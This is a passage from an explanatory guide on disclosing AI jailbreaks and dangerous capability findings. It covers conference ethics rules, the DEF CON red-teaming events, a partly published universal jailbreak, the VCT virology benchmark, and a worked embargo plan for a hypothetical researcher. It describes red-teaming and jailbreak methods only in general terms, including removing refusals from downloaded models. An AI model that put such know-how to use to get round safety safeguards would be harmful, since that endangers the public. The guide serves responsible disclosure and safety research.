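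The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories to the declaration, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies, and reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

The governments also promised confidential channels through which "employees and other relevant stakeholders" could raise concerns about systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. If a country put this into law, a tester there might be able to tell officials about an unfixed jailbreak despite an NDA. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the United States has made no such promise under the declaration.

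## Presenting a dangerous AI finding at a meeting or in a paper

A researcher who has reported a jailbreak to a company usually wants to tell other researchers about it. She then has to follow the conference's rules and decide how much to include in her paper or talk.

### What three conferences required in 2026

NeurIPS and ICML are two of the largest conferences on machine learning. USENIX Security is a leading academic conference on computer security, and USENIX lists jailbreaks among the attacks that papers may study. The 2026 rules differ most on whether authors have to warn the company:

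| | NeurIPS | ICML | USENIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on ethics | A checklist that covers ethics among other things | An impact statement, which can be a stock sentence | An appendix of up to a page |
| Warning the company | Authors should follow the company's own disclosure procedure | No specific rule | Authors should report a flaw on finding it, or justify the delay |
| Dangerous material | Models with a high risk of misuse need safeguards on release | Authors should discuss the risks and, ideally, ways to reduce them | Authors may withhold it if they explain why |

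NeurIPS (2026) refers authors who expose a vulnerability to the "responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This works badly for jailbreaks, because the company may have no procedure for reporting them, or its procedure may not allow the author to publish a paper.

The USENIX rule works better when a company doesn't answer its email. Authors have to state whom they told and what happened, so they can describe the unanswered messages. USENIX also suggests using a coordinator such as CISA when a fix involves many organisations. Reviewers may reject a paper if its authors delayed reporting without a convincing reason.

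At ICML, an author can publish a jailbreak by accident. ICML now releases both the original submission, including supplementary material, and the final version of every accepted paper. If an author includes the full prompts for reviewers and removes them after acceptance, the prompts still become public. Both ICML and NeurIPS also publish the reviews of accepted papers and the authors' replies, so an author can also reveal a jailbreak by answering a reviewer's question about the method. The guidelines in ICML's *Research Ethics* don't mention this risk.

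If a reviewer at either conference is worried about a paper, an ethics committee can comment on it, but only the programme chairs can reject it, in extreme cases. NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's publication for a breach of its ethics code, though anyone who had downloaded the paper would still have it.

Authors can ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opens. A paper from the first of the two 2026 rounds would otherwise have gone online after mid-January, so an embargo until 12 August gave a company almost seven more months to fix the problem. The embargo ends then, even if no one has fixed it.

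For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one and reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper. USENIX expects most papers to need little ethical analysis. That is probably right, but anyone submitting a new jailbreak would be wise to write the appendix anyway. USENIX also asks 2027 authors to show reviewers, in confidence, material they don't intend to publish. This helps reviewers check a result, but it also means more people see the sensitive details.

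Smaller AI safety workshops set their own terms for sharing, and some use the Chatham House Rule. To keep a jailbreak among attendees, they would also need a closed session or an agreement about who may be told, but nobody seems to have surveyed how many add either.

### Two summers of public testing at DEF CON

DEF CON took a much more open approach in August 2023, when it invited attendees to red-team AI models, or attack them to find weaknesses before somebody hostile does. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The White House supported the event.

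The organisers planned to seal the results for several months so that the companies could deal with the flaws, according to a press report, *Meet the hackers who are trying to make AI go rogue*. Writing for the White House, Mislove (2023) said in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the companies would get the data first, that the organisers would then publish a full report, and that they hoped to give approved researchers access to the data. Fortune (2023) expected the findings in about February. They came out on 3 April 2024 (Axios, *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules*, 2024), almost eight months after the event. By then Anthropic, for one, had released a new generation of models.

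The published data contained more than 17,000 conversations but did not show which company's model had produced each answer. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' explanation that this omission made the results harder to analyse. The omission also prevented a ranking of the companies, which would have been unfair because some had supplied research models with little safety training and others complete products with extra safeguards, but it meant customers couldn't learn which products had failed. The organisers also found that the most successful attacks were hard to tell apart from ordinary use, so the companies could not easily have blocked them even with eight months' notice. There seem to be no public figures on how many flaws the companies fixed.

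The 2024 event was smaller and stricter. In *To Err is AI* (2024), McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues describe how 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. According to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce bad answers. In 2023 a single bad answer had been enough.

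Staff from the model's developer sat in the room and judged the reports as they came in. On the first day they introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. So many people submitted jailbreaks that by the evening the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was annoyed by this but went on to document more general failures, and earned $2,350 in all. The judges also learned that their safety filter was set to be more permissive than they had expected.

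The developer held back much less than the companies had in 2023, and changed its public documentation during the event. For example, it ruled out using the model for legal advice after a participant showed that the model gave such advice, sometimes wrongly. Such openness was easier than it would be for a company with a dangerous flagship product, because nobody feared that OLMo would help build a weapon. McGregor and colleagues still call it an open question what a developer should disclose and when.

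The testing platform at the 2024 event recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't mislead the judges by submitting only the model's failures. A trusted third party could keep a similar log of a weapons jailbreak and confirm how often it worked, without showing the audience any prompts. Longpre and Ghosh, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on FLARE-AI, the reporting website.

### Two findings that researchers published in part

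In September 2025 a researcher at MATS, an AI safety training programme, found a universal jailbreak that worked on three of the four leading models tried. The researcher started reporting it that month, but only to companies that had a way to report it. Newer models from SpaceXAI later resisted the jailbreak much better, but the researcher couldn't confirm whether the company had fixed it specifically or had improved its safeguards in general.

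The researcher eventually published test results and a very general outline, kept the prompt private, and offered companies and government AI institutes a fuller report on request. The researcher explained that the companies with a reporting route already knew about the jailbreak, that more awareness seemed good, and that other people had already published every component of it. The researcher admitted being unsure how much detail was safe to share. Even showing which models were most vulnerable would put pressure on their developers but also show attackers the easiest targets.

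The argument about components is weaker than it sounds, because the new finding was how well they worked together. But a well-known jailbreaker independently published a similar jailbreak soon after the researcher found this one, so the idea would not have stayed secret for long.

The second finding concerned a dangerous capability. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)*, wrote 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8%. The paper calls help with such problems "inherently dual-use", meaning useful for both legitimate research and misuse, and argues that governments should treat it like other dual-use technology.

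The group published the scores but not the full set of questions. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training models on them, which would make later scores meaningless, but an outsider who doubts the scores has to ask the group for access. Time's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab* (2025) reported that the group had sent its results to the main AI companies months earlier, and that OpenAI said it had since added safeguards against biological misuse. Telling the companies first is good practice. A high score doesn't prove that a beginner using the model could do the laboratory work.

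### When does publishing help defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether publishing research does more to help attackers or defenders. At the time, AI researchers were arguing about whether to release text-generating models that could produce propaganda, and many were borrowing their conclusions from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication helps attackers to the extent that they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. The benefit to defenders depends on how many more people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence because somebody can write a patch and send it to everyone. They thought nobody could assume the same of AI research.

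Whether publishing a jailbreak reduces misuse depends on how many of the groups that would misuse it already have it, and on how much publication speeds up the fix. Suppose 100 groups would misuse a certain jailbreak, and 10 of them have already found it. If the researcher reports it privately and the company takes 30 days to fix it, those 10 groups have it for a total of 300 group-days. If she publishes it and the embarrassed company fixes it in three days, all 100 groups have it for three days each, which is also 300 group-days. Publication would therefore reduce misuse only if it made the fix more than ten times faster. If 80 groups already had the jailbreak, publication would reduce misuse as long as the fix then took less than 24 days.

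There is some evidence for both of the conditions that would favour publication. Attackers already know about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use them and that Russian cybercriminals have used them. But attackers who know some jailbreaks may not know the one a researcher has found, which may work better. Companies also respond to pressure, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 shutdown. However, that pressure came from a private report, so this case isn't evidence that a researcher has to publish the prompt to get a company's attention.

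The calculation also assumes that the fix works completely and that only one company needs it. The MATS researcher's prompt worked unchanged on several companies' models. If one company fixes a jailbreak like this in three days and another never does, the 90 groups that learned it from the publication can keep using it on the second company's models. If a fix is only partial, people who have seen the prompt can look for variations that get past the new safeguard. They may not even need to see the prompt, since Chainguard found the PHP flaw from a rumour.

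Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that releasing the most capable future models for download could be too dangerous, partly because nobody can make people who have a copy install an improved version. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied to this kind of concern by asking what such a model adds to existing tools like web search. They found too little evidence to answer that for most kinds of misuse. Both papers are about releasing models, but Kapoor and colleagues' question is also worth asking about a jailbreak. If a jailbroken model gives no more help than a library, publishing the details does little harm.

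The best argument for openness is that it lets other people check the claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses companies that declare their models safe without showing the evidence. Outside groups had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but key sections of the company's risk report remained redacted. The paper proposes that the strength of a claim should depend on who can check it. Authors who publish their test materials could make the claim in full. If the materials are too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel would inspect them and the authors would have to qualify the claim slightly. If even the panel can't see them, the authors could mention the result as context but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

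That seems a fair way to treat reassurance but not a warning, which could be true even if nobody is allowed to check it. The proposal covers both, because it applies to any paper that tests whether a model helps with biological weapons, whatever the result. A government institute with secure computers is probably better placed than a panel of academics to check the most dangerous material.

### A jailbreak six weeks before a workshop

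Arguments about whether to publish "a jailbreak" tend to treat it as a single secret, when its parts carry very different risks. Suppose that on 1 June a researcher called Nadia finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. All three run their models on their own computers. She is due to speak on 13 July at a workshop for sixty people, and she has not signed a non-disclosure agreement. This is one reasonable plan:

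| Part of the finding | Who is told, and when | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | The companies on 2 June, everybody on 13 July | Embargo until the talk |
| How severe it is | The companies and a government AI institute on 2 June, everybody on 13 July as an overall grade | Embargo until the talk |
| Which models it affects | Each company on 2 June, the public after the last fix | Embargo, reviewed on 31 August if a fix is still missing |
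| The general class of method | The companies on 2 June, safeguard engineers from other developers on 13 July if the fixes are in place, the public once the fixes block the whole class | Closed session, labelled AMBER+STRICT |
| The exact prompts | The companies and one tester at the institute on 2 June, vetted researchers later | AMBER+STRICT and encrypted, then managed access |
| The harmful outputs | One or two named specialists at each company on 2 June, and nobody else | RED, and everyone deletes them after the fix |

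The existence of a universal jailbreak is the least sensitive part of the finding, because everyone in the field already assumes that leading models have them. With a program like PHP, news of a serious flaw would show people where to look. Here the useful clues are the names of the models and the class of method, so Nadia keeps both out of the programme and gives her talk a dull title.

A model's outputs may be more dangerous than the prompts that produced them. A prompt stops working on AI companies' models once they block it, but correct instructions for a weapon remain just as dangerous. A researcher should therefore stop collecting answers as soon as she has enough to prove the problem, and shouldn't show them on a slide, even in a blurred screenshot.

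Nadia reports the jailbreak on the second day because somebody else may find it. At the 1% daily rate of rediscovery used earlier for embargoes, the chance of that happening before the workshop is about one in three. Unlike the Linux distributors, the companies don't have to release their fixes simultaneously, because outsiders can't take a hosted model apart to see what has changed. Each company can release its fix as soon as it is ready. Nadia asks for fixes by 29 June, which leaves her two weeks to test them, and tells the companies in her first message what she will say on 13 July if they are late.

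If Birch then needs until 27 July, she gives the public part of the talk and postpones the closed session. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the information each day, telling all sixty people about the class of method two weeks before the last fix would carry about an 8% risk of a leak. Telling only fifteen engineers would reduce the risk to about 2%, which might be worth taking if their own models are likely to have the same weakness. The organisers can also apply the Chatham House Rule to the discussion, so an engineer from Alder can admit its filters missed the attack for months.

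**If people can download Cedar's model,** the embargo on it has no natural end, because Cedar can't fix every copy. Nadia should privately tell the large cloud companies that host the model, since they can add their own filters. Keeping the jailbreak secret protects the downloaded copies less than it seems to, because a skilled user could train the refusals out of a copy without any jailbreak. Secrecy still protects Alder and Birch, and keeps an easy method away from people who lack that skill. Nadia would publish the jailbreak's existence and severity on 13 July as planned, name Cedar's model once the cloud companies had their filters, and never publish the prompts.

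**If Birch doesn't reply,** she tries another address after three days and asks CERT/CC to make contact after a week. Revealing the method at the workshop to force Birch to act would endanger the public in order to punish a company. She can say on 13 July that one of three companies has not answered in six weeks, and tell the government institute which one. Naming Birch publicly would put more pressure on it but would also tell attackers whose model is still vulnerable. She might reasonably name Birch publicly on 31 August, giving the severity and the date of her first report but still not the method. Without a deadline like this, a company could keep its failure secret indefinitely by ignoring reports.

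**If the finding leaks on the night of 12 July,** her response depends on what got out. If a post reveals only that someone will present a universal jailbreak the next day, very little changes, and she shouldn't confirm or correct guesses about the models. If the post describes the class of method, she should alert the companies that night so that they can switch on stricter filters, even though these will block some honest users for a few days. She should also assume that people are already using AI models to work out the rest.

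A leak of the full prompt ends most of the embargo. The companies need to block it within hours, and their customers need to know that the safeguards may fail in the meantime. Nadia can publish the short notice she wrote for this purpose in June, which gives the severity, the affected models and any precautions. She still shouldn't repost the prompt or release the outputs, because many people who hear about a leak never find the original. The closed session can go ahead and will probably be more useful than she planned, since the engineers now have an attack to deal with.

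### A dangerous capability that nobody can fix

Now suppose Nadia's group finds that Alder's newest model gives beginners substantial help with a biological attack, even when they ask in ordinary ways. Alder can restrict who uses the model, but it can't easily remove the knowledge without making the model worse at legitimate biology. Other companies may be a few months from releasing similar models.

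In this case officials need to hear about the finding at the same time as Alder, because they may have to prepare hospitals, warn DNA companies or decide whether the next model needs a test before release. They can't do much with a researcher's assurance that something is dangerous, so the group should let a government institute run the test itself, on secure computers. The group should also record in writing what it has and hasn't shown. A phone call would be a poor substitute, given that Anthropic and the White House came to disagree about what Amazon had found in Fable 5. Other developers should hear next, so that they can test their own models.

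The embargo needs an end date from the start, perhaps sixty days after the first report, because there is no fix to wait for. On that day the group would publish a general description of the test and say what it found and how severe the result is. The questions and answers would stay under managed access, since only vetted researchers need them, to check the result. Naming the model does little harm if only approved users can access it by then. If anyone can download it, the group could leave out the name, but readers will probably guess it because only a few models are that capable.

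If officials ask for more time, the group should agree as long as the officials can say how they will use it, such as to finish new screening software. A request to wait indefinitely is harder to justify, because legislators can't decide how to handle future dangerous models if they have never heard of an existing one.
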